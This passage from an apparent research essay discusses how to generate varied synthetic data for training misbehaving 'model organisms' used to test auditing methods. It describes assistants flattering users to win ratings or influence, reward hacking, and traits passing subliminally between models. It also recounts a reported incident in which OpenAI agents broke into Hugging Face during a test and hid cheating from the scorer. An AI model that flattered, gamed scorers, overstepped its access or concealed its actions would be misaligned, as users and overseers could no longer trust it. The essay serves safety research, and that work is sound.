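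A second set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. This time the documents worked as intended, and models that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The paper attributes the difference to SDF being able to create a new association more easily than it can override an old one. That explanation fits both results, but the experiments used only one model and one training environment.

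The study did not compare more and less varied documents, so it doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues. But it suggests that an organism can pass their indirect tests without having learned the belief deeply enough to affect later training. The paper also suggests that documents about the specific hacks in the training environment might have worked better than its more general ones, in which case a narrower dataset would have been better for that purpose.

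### What stays the same when the prompts change

A builder's habits also affect the prompts it writes for itself. Slocum and colleagues found that simply asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs exposed many implanted facts. Words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and the organisms had apparently learned to associate the false fact with them. Staged expansion had varied the document types and ideas, but the documents still overused these words.

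Although one is a magazine essay about reward hacking and the other is a museum label from the second set, both sample documents published with *Shallow Beliefs* present their subjects as surprising. The essay's subtitle calls its subject "counterintuitive" and promises "something surprising", and the label's subtitle announces an "unexpected philosophical connection". Both also support their claims with precise invented statistics, such as a correlation of 0.89 across 137 models.

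The essay also shows how a habit can pass from one stage to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it from an idea that already contained the word "counterintuitive", so filtering the ideas by subject would not have helped. Two documents are too few to show how common any of this is, but a researcher could easily count such words in the lists of ideas before generating documents.

Slocum and colleagues recommend telling the builder not to describe the implanted fact as surprising. An instruction like this works only for habits that researchers have already noticed. Names are easier to deal with, because researchers can vary or remove the ones a builder overuses without weakening the organism. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with real or different fictional ones, or removed them entirely, the implanted belief remained just as strong.

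Motives are harder to vary than names because the methods above don't specifically prompt the builder to change them. A new document type or profession changes the setting. Showing the builder its recent output discourages repeated subjects, but would discourage repeated motives only if the prompt mentioned motives. If the builder defaults to a good rating as the reason for flattery, it can use that reason in 33,000 different situations.

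### A grid of motives, acts and settings

Researchers can avoid this by stating the motive in the prompt. Suppose they want conversations in which an assistant flatters people either to get a good rating or to gain influence over their decisions. Crossing these two motives with two acts and two settings gives eight kinds of conversation.

| Motive and setting | Praises weak work | Agrees with a false claim |
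|---|---|---|
| Good rating, poem | Calls a clumsy poem superb after the user says they rate every answer | Agrees that a limerick is a sonnet after the user says they rate every answer |
| Good rating, business plan | Calls a hopeless café plan excellent after the user says they rate every answer | Agrees that cafés rarely fail after the user says they rate every answer |
| Influence, poem | Calls a clumsy poem superb, then presses the user to accept its choice of publisher | Agrees that a limerick is a sonnet, then presses the user to accept its choice of publisher |
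| Influence, business plan | Calls a hopeless café plan excellent, then presses the user to accept its choice of supplier | Agrees that cafés rarely fail, then presses the user to accept its choice of supplier |

Each motive has to produce visibly different text, because the organism learns only from the text. In this grid, the rating-seeker responds to a remark about ratings, and the influence-seeker follows its flattery with a recommendation.

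The dataset also needs matching conversations in which the assistant has no reason to flatter. For the first row, the user could show the same poem and mention that ratings are switched off, and the assistant would give an honest opinion. Wang and Mannby used similar pairs, giving their organism the same coding task with and without other agents. Without such pairs, the organism could learn to flatter everybody, whether or not the prompt gives it a motive.

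Training a separate organism for each motive is probably better than training one organism on the whole grid. An organism trained on several motives may learn only the flattery they have in common. Two organisms trained to perform the same act for different motives would also let researchers test whether an auditing method can tell them apart.

A larger grid with four motives, three acts and five settings has 60 combinations. With 3,000 scenarios, the number AuditBench uses for each behaviour, each combination would get 50 scenarios. The next table compares this with letting the builder choose the motive, using the invented percentages from the earlier example of sharpening. The middle row assumes that the builder follows the assigned motive 70% of the time and otherwise chooses motives at its usual rates.

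| Who chooses the motive | Good rating | Repeat visits | Avoiding an argument | Influence | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 1,920 | 810 | 240 | 30 | 2.4 |
| The prompt, followed 70% of the time | 1,101 | 768 | 597 | 534 | 3.8 |
| The prompt, always followed | 750 | 750 | 750 | 750 | 4 |

Adding more settings would not change the first row unless the builder associated certain settings with certain motives. Assigning the motive helps a great deal even when the builder often ignores the instruction, because researchers can have a judge model from another company label each conversation and replace those with the wrong motive. If the builder complied 70% of the time, they would need about 1.4 attempts per usable conversation about influence, compared with 100 if they waited for the builder to choose that motive itself.

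Some combinations will not make sense. An assistant can hardly flatter a user to avoid an argument with someone who has shown no sign of disagreeing. Askin found that models trained on misaligned data misbehaved more on prompts that left more room for misbehaviour. It is better to drop an implausible combination than to generate conversations for it in which the assistant misbehaves for no apparent reason.

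The list of motives also limits how varied the grid can be. If the researchers ask the builder for that list, they will get the motives it generates most readily, even if they ask for thirty. If they write the list themselves, they may still choose many of the same ones.

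## Using several builder models

A second builder may suggest motives for the grid that the first would leave out, and it can write part of the data with its own phrasing, situations and excuses. How much this adds depends mostly on how different the two builders are.

### The arithmetic of mixing

Suppose that researchers let each builder choose why an assistant flatters its users. The shares below are invented.

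| Builder | Good rating | Repeat visits | Avoiding an argument | Influence | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2.2 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 2.5 |
| C | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 2.2 |
| Half A, half B | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Half A, half C | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 3.7 |

Mixing A's data with B's barely helps, and the mixture is slightly less varied than B's data alone. C's data is no more varied than A's, but their most common outputs differ, so mixing them raises the effective number to 3.7 out of a possible 4.

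The entropy of an equal mixture is the average of the builders' entropies plus a term called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much their distributions differ. Taking exponentials gives

effective number of the mixture = geometric mean of the builders' effective numbers × exp(divergence)

For two builders, the last factor ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 2, if they have nothing in common. It is 1.007 for A and B and 1.65 for A and C.

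Researchers can estimate this factor before paying for a full dataset by giving each candidate builder the same prompts, labeling the motives in a few hundred conversations and calculating the divergence. With 200 conversations from each, two identical builders could show a gain of up to about 1% by chance, so researchers could not distinguish B from A but could easily distinguish C.

A mixture can't contain a motive that none of its builders writes. Neither A nor B writes conversations about influence, so an even mix of their data has none either. Researchers can get those conversations from a single builder by assigning the motive in the prompt, so a second builder is most useful for whatever the prompt doesn't specify.

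### How alike different companies' models are

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real users' requests and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models. For each prompt, they picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinctive answer. Across pairs of models, the average similarity between answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and they warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

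*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a proper baseline. If the models were completely interchangeable, a set of 50 answers would come from about 22 of them. The reported figure of 8 lies between 1 and 22, and nobody knows what number 25 truly different writers would produce.

The original study compared its similarity scores only with those for pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded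 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

That remaining effect concerns repeated sampling from a single model, and the evidence about different models is weaker. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, while the average similarity between two models was as low as 0.71. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different sets of models and prompts, but it suggests that some pairs of models overlap little more than different ideas do. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

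Their data also gives a reason for caution about mixing. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and labelled what each answer compared time to. Across all 15 models, 85% of the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so most subjects would show more variety, but nobody has measured whether motives for misbehaviour vary as little as metaphors about time.

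Changing the prompt made the answers more varied on most measures. Telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled the number of independent directions in which the pooled embeddings varied. The evidence that the ideas became more varied was weaker. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before. Embeddings can therefore become more varied without a clear gain in ideas, which is another reason to count motives directly.

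### What happened when researchers combined models

Tripto and colleagues compared mixing models with giving one model more specific prompts. They used 35 models from nine providers to write comments on YouTube videos, with up to about 15 models per video. The prompt always gave the video's details, and in some conditions it also assigned an "aspect", such as a technical comparison or a short joke, found by clustering people's real comments. The table ranks the conditions by how varied the comments were.

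| Rank | Meaning and wording | Tone, such as sentiment, humour and sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | People |
| 2 | Several models with aspects, and one model with aspects (about equal) | Several models |
| 3 | Several models | Several models with aspects |
| 4 | One model with varied sampling settings | One model with aspects |
| 5 | One model | One model |

Telling one model what to write about increased variety in meaning and wording more than adding models did. Adding models was better for varying tone, though the mix of tones matched people's less closely than when the prompts also assigned aspects to write about. Variety rose sharply with the first few extra models and then levelled off. Models from the same provider were consistently more alike than models from different providers.

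The aspects gave the models information about what people had written, which may have made results in those conditions look better than they should. But when a language model proposed the aspects for newer videos instead, the gap between human and generated comments stayed about the same.

If the finding for YouTube comments also holds for organism data, a grid of motives and acts should supply most of the variety, since researchers can assign a motive just as they can assign an aspect. Extra builders would mainly vary how the assistant sounds when it flatters or makes excuses. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't measure motives or misbehaviour.

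It is less clear how much of the added variety reaches the trained model. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on answers to the same set of questions. The answers came from one Llama model, a mix of four models from different companies, or people. They then measured how well the original Llama could predict each trained model's answers to new questions, using perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and rises as the text becomes less predictable.

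| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity of the trained 8B model's answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 1.26 |
| Four small models | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |
| No further training | 1.30 |

By this measure, using four builders closed about 8% of the gap between one builder and people. Even that may overstate the benefit of using several, because the single builder was always a Llama model, so its text was already easy for Llama to predict. A single builder from another company might have raised the perplexity just as much. Repeating the experiment with each of the other three models as the only builder would settle this.

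### When a builder's style gives the answer away

Using several builders can make an organism worse if each builder writes a different kind of conversation. Suppose builder A writes all the conversations in which the assistant flatters the user, and builder B writes all the ordinary ones. A source classifier could separate the two kinds perfectly without detecting any flattery. If the builders also write the users' messages, the organism could learn to flatter only users who write like builder A.

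Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar problem in safety training. They used DPO to train six models to refuse harmful requests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the better answer and the model being trained wrote the worse one. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet the models remained easy to jailbreak. In another version, the model wrote both answers and a reward model chose between them. Training was slower, but the resulting models were the safest.

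A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own by a wide margin, so the models had probably learned GPT-4o's style instead of how to refuse. The versions scored almost the same on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Pooling answers from up to 11 models and letting a reward model choose the best and worst worked better than pairing GPT-4o's answers with the trained model's, but not as well as using the trained model's answers alone. A reward model may consistently prefer some builders, in which case the model that wrote an answer still predicts whether it is labeled better.

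Dividing the behaviours among builders confounds behaviour with builder across a collection of organisms. If builder A writes the flattery data and builder B writes the secret loyalty data, an auditing method could distinguish the two faults by style alone. If the flattery organisms proved easier to audit, researchers could not tell whether the behaviour or the builder was the reason.

AuditBench avoids the worst of this because Claude models played the assistant throughout. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages in the demonstrations and not in the other training data, so an organism could partly learn to misbehave with users who write like Sonnet. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 write both the misaligned and the aligned responses, so they could not be distinguished by which model wrote them.

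With several builders, the solution is a crossed design, in which every builder writes examples of every behaviour as well as harmless examples. At AuditBench's scale, each of four builders would write 750 of the 3,000 demonstrations and 750 of the 3,000 ordinary conversations for each behaviour, including the users' messages. Style would then correlate with the builder but not with the behaviour. If each builder instead writes a full dataset, researchers can also train one organism per builder and hold out one builder's organisms for testing.

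*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. It used generated dialogues to train classifiers to recognise what users wanted, and varying the style of the dialogues helped more than varying their topics. The paper's interpretation is that varied style stops the classifier from associating a style with a category.

Crossing also makes it possible to measure a builder's effect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell a test from real use. They had six models each judge transcripts of real use from all six. The generating model explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and all six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Because every judge scored every generator's transcripts, Li and colleagues could attribute this to the generators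 rather than to judges favouring their own model family.

The difference persisted when the judging model rewrote the last nine messages of each conversation, much as a model's signature survives paraphrasing. The transcripts came from different users with different tasks, which could also have affected the scores, but a further analysis found that style was the main cause. Researchers who build model organisms can avoid these differences in users and tasks by giving every builder model the same scenarios.

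### Refusals and uneven quality

A crossed design is harder to keep balanced if some builders refuse to write misbehaviour. Researchers often explain the purpose to the builder. For example, the prompt in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* tells Sonnet 4.5 that the examples are for alignment research and that it is not endorsing the behaviour. No published work appears to compare how often different builders refuse such requests.

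Suppose researchers ask each of two builders for 1,500 misaligned and 1,500 harmless conversations. Builder A refuses to write 40% of its misaligned ones, so Builder B writes the missing 600. The last column shows how often someone who knew only which builder wrote a conversation could correctly guess whether it was misaligned.

| Arrangement | Misaligned, from A and B | Harmless, from A and B | Correct guesses |
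|---|---|---|---|
| Each builder writes one kind | 3,000 and 0 | 0 and 3,000 | 100% |
| B fills in for A's refusals | 900 and 2,100 | 1,500 and 1,500 | 60% |
| The harmless conversations are rebalanced to match | 900 and 2,100 | 900 and 2,100 | 50% |

Rebalancing the harmless conversations removes the clue across the whole dataset, but A will probably refuse the most serious scenarios, so B's style would still be correlated with the worst behaviour. Researchers could keep only the scenarios that both builders completed, but the data would then be milder. They could also replace A with a helpful-only model from the same company, if they have access to one.

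Adding builders can also lower the quality of the data. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026) trained speech recognition on 500 generated conversations and varied how many language models had written them. The best pair of builders had an error rate 0.19 percentage points lower than the best single builder. The error rate was higher with the best set of three (17.87%) and higher still with five (18.27%). Because the total was fixed, each conversation from a weaker builder replaced one from a better builder.

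A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will work as a builder. *BeyondWeb* (2025) trained models on web text rewritten by various generators, and stronger generators did not reliably produce more useful text. Inventing a deceptive assistant is a different task from rewriting a web page, so researchers should test whether each builder's conversations show the intended behaviour convincingly. If only one builder's do, the organism will learn the behaviour mostly from that builder, however many conversations the others write.

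### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A builder can also pass on traits that do not appear in its text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, discarded any output that contained anything else, and trained a student on the rest. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, it often began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output also moves it towards the other's behaviour in other contexts.

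An instruction alone can give the teacher its trait. A builder playing a role could therefore pass on a trait even after researchers had filtered it out of the conversations, at least to an organism built on the same model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights. They found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded if the system prompt changed between training and testing.

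In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a separately tuned learning rate for each size of LoRA addition. The effect then weakened steadily as the addition grew. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest addition and 3% of the time with full training. With far more data, full training passed on the preference too. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require LoRA, although LoRA makes it much stronger. Because LoRA is a common choice for fine-tuning, organism researchers can't dismiss the problem.

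Whether traits pass between different models matters more for the choice of builder. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
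|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without them. Other results support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of a Qwen model practised counting letters and then answered ordinary instructions. Training the original model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy by up to 32.5 points. A Nemotron model scored 9.5% after similar training, compared with 9.3% for its control.

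Preferences sometimes transfer between model families through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues report that the prose in these cases usually still contains faint hints of the preference, which people and language-model judges can often find. These hints are in the content of the text, so stricter filtering could reduce them.

AuditBench's organisms are Llama and Qwen models trained on Claude's text, so subliminal learning is unlikely to have affected them much. The risk would grow if researchers added Llama 3.3 70B to the builders for an organism based on the same model, because its traits would pass on much more strongly than those of the other builders. The simplest precaution is to exclude the organism's own model family from the builders, as *The Model Organism Lottery* did when it trained its students. Testing for the builder's known traits is less reliable, because *Cross-Trait Transfer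 in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead.

### Builders that learned from one another

Two companies' models may also be alike because one learned from the other's output, or because both learned from a third model's. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.81 to GPT-4o's and 0.82 to a Qwen model's. They suggest shared data sources or training on generated text as possible causes, but tested neither. Developers do train on other models' output, as with Olmo 3 Think, but most don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to trace its sources.

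Researchers can choose builders by the differences they measure in a pilot, without knowing why some are similar. A DeepSeek model and a GPT model that give the same motives in the same proportions count as one builder for this purpose. But the pilot compares the candidates only with each other, so it can't detect motives that all of them omit. Candidates that learned about misbehaving AI from the same stories and research papers could omit the same motives even if they differ in many small ways.

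## Human examples, real incidents and base models as starting material

To find motives that every candidate builder omits, researchers need starting material that didn't come from an assistant model. People can write examples for the builder to follow, real incidents can supply motives that nobody thought of, and a base model can write rough drafts for an assistant model to improve. Nobody appears to have compared these sources on organism data, so most of the evidence comes from maths problems, emails and general instructions.

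### A few written examples

A language model given several examples in its prompt tends to write more of the same kind, so a little human writing can seed a large dataset. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) generated training data for GPT-3 this way. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks to start a pool. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. The team added a new instruction only if its overlap with every existing one was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. This produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each human-written one.

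The instructions were fairly varied. Those that paired one of the 20 most common verbs with one of that verb's four most common objects made up 14% of the set. This somewhat understates the repetition, because the team could extract a verb and object from only about half of the instructions. Among those, the share was about 28%. Quality was a bigger problem. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% also came with a suitable input and a correct answer.

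GPT-3 was a base model, so *Self-Instruct* doesn't show that a modern assistant would produce as much variety from 175 seeds. *Self-Instruct* also found that when GPT-3 had to invent sentences for a task on detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical ones. The team fixed this by choosing the answer first and then asking for a sentence to match it. A grid that assigns the motive in advance works the same way.

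Other projects have reused the same seeds. Alpaca, an instruction dataset from 2023, also started from 175 seed tasks, and *REFINE-AF* (2025) took its seeds directly from *Self-Instruct*. Organism researchers who share a set of human examples would link their datasets in a similar way, even if they used different builders.

### When examples narrow the output

A model generating data from an example may copy the example's length, tone or plot instead of the feature the researchers wanted it to learn. This is called anchoring. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a single example makes the output more relevant but less diverse, and that several examples can still lead the model to repeat their patterns. AuditBench took this risk when it gave Opus 4.1 one worked example to imitate for all fourteen narratives.

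Changing the examples from call to call doesn't always make the output more varied. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write emails and school maths problems in several ways. The table gives the average similarity between items, so lower numbers mean more variety. The last row is for a base model, which saw the same three examples every time.

| Method | Emails | Maths problems |
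|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same three examples in every call | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, different examples in each call | 0.511 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, several items in one call | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base model | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Rotating the examples made the emails less alike but the maths problems more alike. The content of the examples may matter more than how often they change. For instance, Fortier and colleagues' base model wrote far fewer river metaphors when shown less conventional examples.

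Seeds can narrow an audit as well as a dataset. Petri is an auditing agent that expands short seed instructions into conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on each organism with 106 of its default instructions and gave their own agent the 50 most notable transcripts. Their agent identified Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but Animal Welfare in 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. They blame the default instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. This is plausible, though they didn't try another set.

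Giving the builder an outline of each example instead of the full text can limit anchoring. An outline might describe a user who mentions rating every answer and an assistant that then praises a weak poem. The builder can use the motive without copying the original wording.

Researchers would also need to know how many seeds are enough. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) varies the diversity of its datasets by changing the number of seed topics, and the same design would work with motives. Suppose researchers write 20 outlines, each with a different motive, and show the builder three at random in each call. If the builder followed one of the three at random, each motive would get about 150 of 3,000 conversations, compared with 30 for a motive that the builder chooses 1% of the time. Generating equal-sized datasets from 5, 20 and 80 outlines would show whether the number of motives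 in the data keeps rising as outlines are added.

### Rewriting real text

Human text is more varied than generated text, but most of the measured difference is in wording. Schaffelder and Gatt measured a lexical diversity of 89.2 for human answers and 79.6 for synthetic ones. The average distance in meaning was 0.971 for human answers and 0.951 for synthetic ones, though average distance is a poor measure and could hide a larger gap. A few hundred human seed examples would pass on only part of this variety, because the builder still writes everything else.

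Researchers can keep more diversity in generated data by starting each item from a real text. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite every item in a real dataset to meet some condition, such as containing no private information, while changing as little as possible. They argue that the result keeps the diversity of the original. At worst, the rewriting takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same data, which is a lot of computation for a web-scale dataset but not for a few thousand conversations.

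For a flattery organism, researchers could take real conversations and have the builder rewrite only the assistant's turns so that the assistant flatters the user. The users' requests and spelling mistakes would be genuine, but the builder would still decide how the flattery sounds and what motive, if any, the assistant reveals.

Starting from existing text doesn't necessarily make an organism harder to audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the submarine organisms trained on rewritten answers were generally easier to read than those trained on text written from scratch.

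### Outside material that a model wrote

Researchers who want real text should check where a dataset came from. AuditBench's 3,000 ordinary conversations for each behaviour start from prompts in UltraChat, a dataset that "does not involve human queries", according to *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced it.

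They built it in three parts:

| Part | Starting material | What ChatGPT wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the world | 30 broad topics from ChatGPT, and 10,000 people, places and things common in Wikipedia | Subtopics and questions |
| Writing tasks | 20 types of text, such as stories and emails | Instructions, most of which it then made more detailed |
| Work on existing text | 10,000 passages from C4, a collection of web pages | Five instructions for each passage |

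One copy of ChatGPT then played the user and another played the assistant. Ding and colleagues told the first copy to adopt various personalities, partly because it otherwise tended to start acting like an assistant. They also removed excessive politeness, such as repeated thanks. The web passages and Wikipedia subjects bring in outside content, but ChatGPT wrote the requests. UltraChat did well on diversity measures against seven other instruction datasets, but the comparison included no conversations with real users.

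A weakness of AuditBench's design is that the users in its demonstrations write like Claude Sonnet 4.5, while those in its ordinary conversations write like a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Training counted errors only on the assistant's turns, but the organism still read the users' messages and could have learned to tell the two groups of users apart. Using real users' prompts only in the ordinary conversations wouldn't fix this, because the two sets of prompts would still come from different sources.

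### A motive from a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, read the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

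Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. They also believed the scorer would check how they reached an answer, so the right answer alone wouldn't be enough. OpenAI apparently hadn't included any such check.

An earlier news article, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gives the motive as stealing the test's solutions. A builder writing about a similar break-in might well choose that more obvious explanation. The builder could also easily choose one of the motives that dominate Tice and colleagues' documents, such as survival or acquiring resources.

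The incident had other unusual features that a stock account might miss. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea of an AI that cares only about its own score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a shorter post with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to hide evidence of cheating, but mainly from the automated scorer. A dataset in which the assistant always hides its behaviour from a person would leave out this kind of concealment.

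METR's finding is good evidence that real motives can differ from the obvious ones, but it is still a judgement inferred from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and analysed them by relying heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Greenblatt also reports a mixture of motives, with some agents seeking particular solutions or shared resources. About 700 agents took part, but they worked together and most of the activity came from one internal model, so the incident is closer to one example than to 700 independent ones.

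A builder might have thought of this motive anyway. Researchers could test this by asking several builders for thirty reasons an agent might attack an outside company during a test. They should use models trained before August 2026, since the training data of newer ones may include the report.

Researchers can use an incident as a seed by keeping its structure and changing the setting. Suppose an assistant has to balance accounts that can't balance because they contain an error. It believes that an auditor will check its method, so it searches the auditor's private files to learn which steps matter. A matching version keeps the act nearly identical but changes the motive, so the assistant searches the same files for last year's approved figures to copy. Neither version needs any technical detail from the original attack.

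Incident records also have gaps, since few people would report an assistant for flattering them. More material may soon be available, though. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies and wants the most serious ones investigated to learn what motives were behind them and how training produced those motives.

### Misbehaviour that nobody wrote

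Some model organisms develop a fault without written examples of it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any that exploit a flaw in the scoring. The Llama models in *Shallow Beliefs* learned to reward hack this way.

Arcadia Alignment distinguishes two kinds of realism that help in judging such organisms. Training realism is whether the fault would arise and persist in a development process that a company might use. Behavioural realism is whether the finished model otherwise acts like one that a company might deploy. Reinforcement learning can improve training realism because no builder has to demonstrate the fault, but it doesn't guarantee behavioural realism, since a model can lose abilities while it learns to cheat.

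Researchers give up some control with this kind of organism. They can design a test that is easy to cheat on, but they can't choose exactly which other faults will follow, and in *Shallow Beliefs* the amount of misalignment varied from run to run. They also have no reliable record of why the model cheats, whereas with a written organism they can compare an auditor's answer with the motive in the training data. Organisms that learned in the same flawed environment may also resemble one another, just as organisms from one builder do.

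A commenter on Arcadia Alignment's note suggested a compromise in which researchers sample many responses from the model they plan to train, then train it on the rare ones that already show the fault. The data would then be in the model's own style. But if the fault appears once in 1,000 responses, collecting 3,000 demonstrations would take about 3 million samples. Arcadia Alignment proposes starting the model's answer or reasoning with a stated goal and letting the behaviour follow, though it hasn't yet tested whether this produces more natural organisms.

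### Drafts from a base model

Base models often produce more varied text than assistant models but follow instructions poorly, so BARE (Base-Refine) uses both. A base model receives three examples and continues the pattern with a new item. An assistant model then edits each item separately, correcting errors and improving the style without changing the theme.

The variety comes from the first stage. With Llama 3.1 70B, the base model's items were less alike than the assistant's on three of four tasks, even though Zhu and colleagues sampled the base model at a lower temperature. When the models wrote messages for 20 online discussion groups and chose the group themselves, the base model covered 19 groups and the assistant covered 12 or 14 (the paper gives both figures). This result is the closest to the problem of motives, because the model had to choose the category itself.

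The exception was a coding task, where the base model copied phrases from its examples and produced items that were more alike than the assistant's. A base model can therefore anchor on its examples too. Its advantage over good prompting may also be small. The paper says prompting methods didn't meaningfully improve the variety of emails, but in its results GPT-4o came close to the base model's variety when it wrote several emails in one call.

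To see whether the drafts make better training data, the team trained a small Llama model on 1,000 generated maths problems and tested it on 500 real ones. Its accuracy before training was 21.8%.

| Who wrote the drafts | Unedited | Edited by Llama assistant | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama assistant | 17.8% or 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.8% |

Editing hardly changed how similar the problems were, regardless of which model wrote the drafts. Base drafts led to higher accuracy than assistant drafts with both editors, by 4.4 and 5 percentage points. With 500 test problems, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so neither difference is convincing alone, though both are in the same direction. Switching the editor from Llama to GPT-4o raised accuracy slightly more than switching from assistant drafts to base drafts.

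The paper's claimed 101% improvement compares 35.8% with 17.8% for the assistant's data. Elsewhere, the paper gives 22.4% for the same assistant data, which would make the improvement 60%, and part of that comes from using GPT-4o as the editor. Results on other tasks were mixed. On the coding task, BARE data raised accuracy from 20.6% to 28.1% with 8-billion-parameter builders. With 70-billion-parameter builders, it reached 25.6%, no better than the 26.0% from the assistant's data alone.

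Base models can also score misleadingly high on measures of variety, because nonsense is varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) proposes dividing the number of valid outputs with different meanings by the total number of outputs. If a base model wrote 1,000 drafts containing 60 different usable ideas, it would score 6%, however strange the rest were. For organism data, a draft would be valid only if the assistant clearly showed the target behaviour.

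BARE is harder to apply to organisms because conversations with an assistant are full of assistant-like phrases, and Fortier and colleagues found that an assistant-like opening pushed a base model towards its most common metaphor. It may be better for the base model to draft short accounts of what an assistant did and why, written like case reports, and for an assistant model to turn them into conversations. The assistant model could undo some of the benefit by making a subtle deception cruder, as leading models tended to do when Yi and colleagues had them play villains. A judge should therefore label the act and motive before and after editing and discard items in which either changed.

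The base model was also trained on fiction about scheming machines, so its drafts may repeat familiar motives even when the settings are new. The best-known companies seldom offer access to their base models, so researchers will mostly have to use open ones, which they also use to build organisms. Choosing a base model from a different family than the organism's would reduce the risk of passing on hidden traits.

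### Choosing between them

| Starting material | Cost | Control over the target behaviour | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
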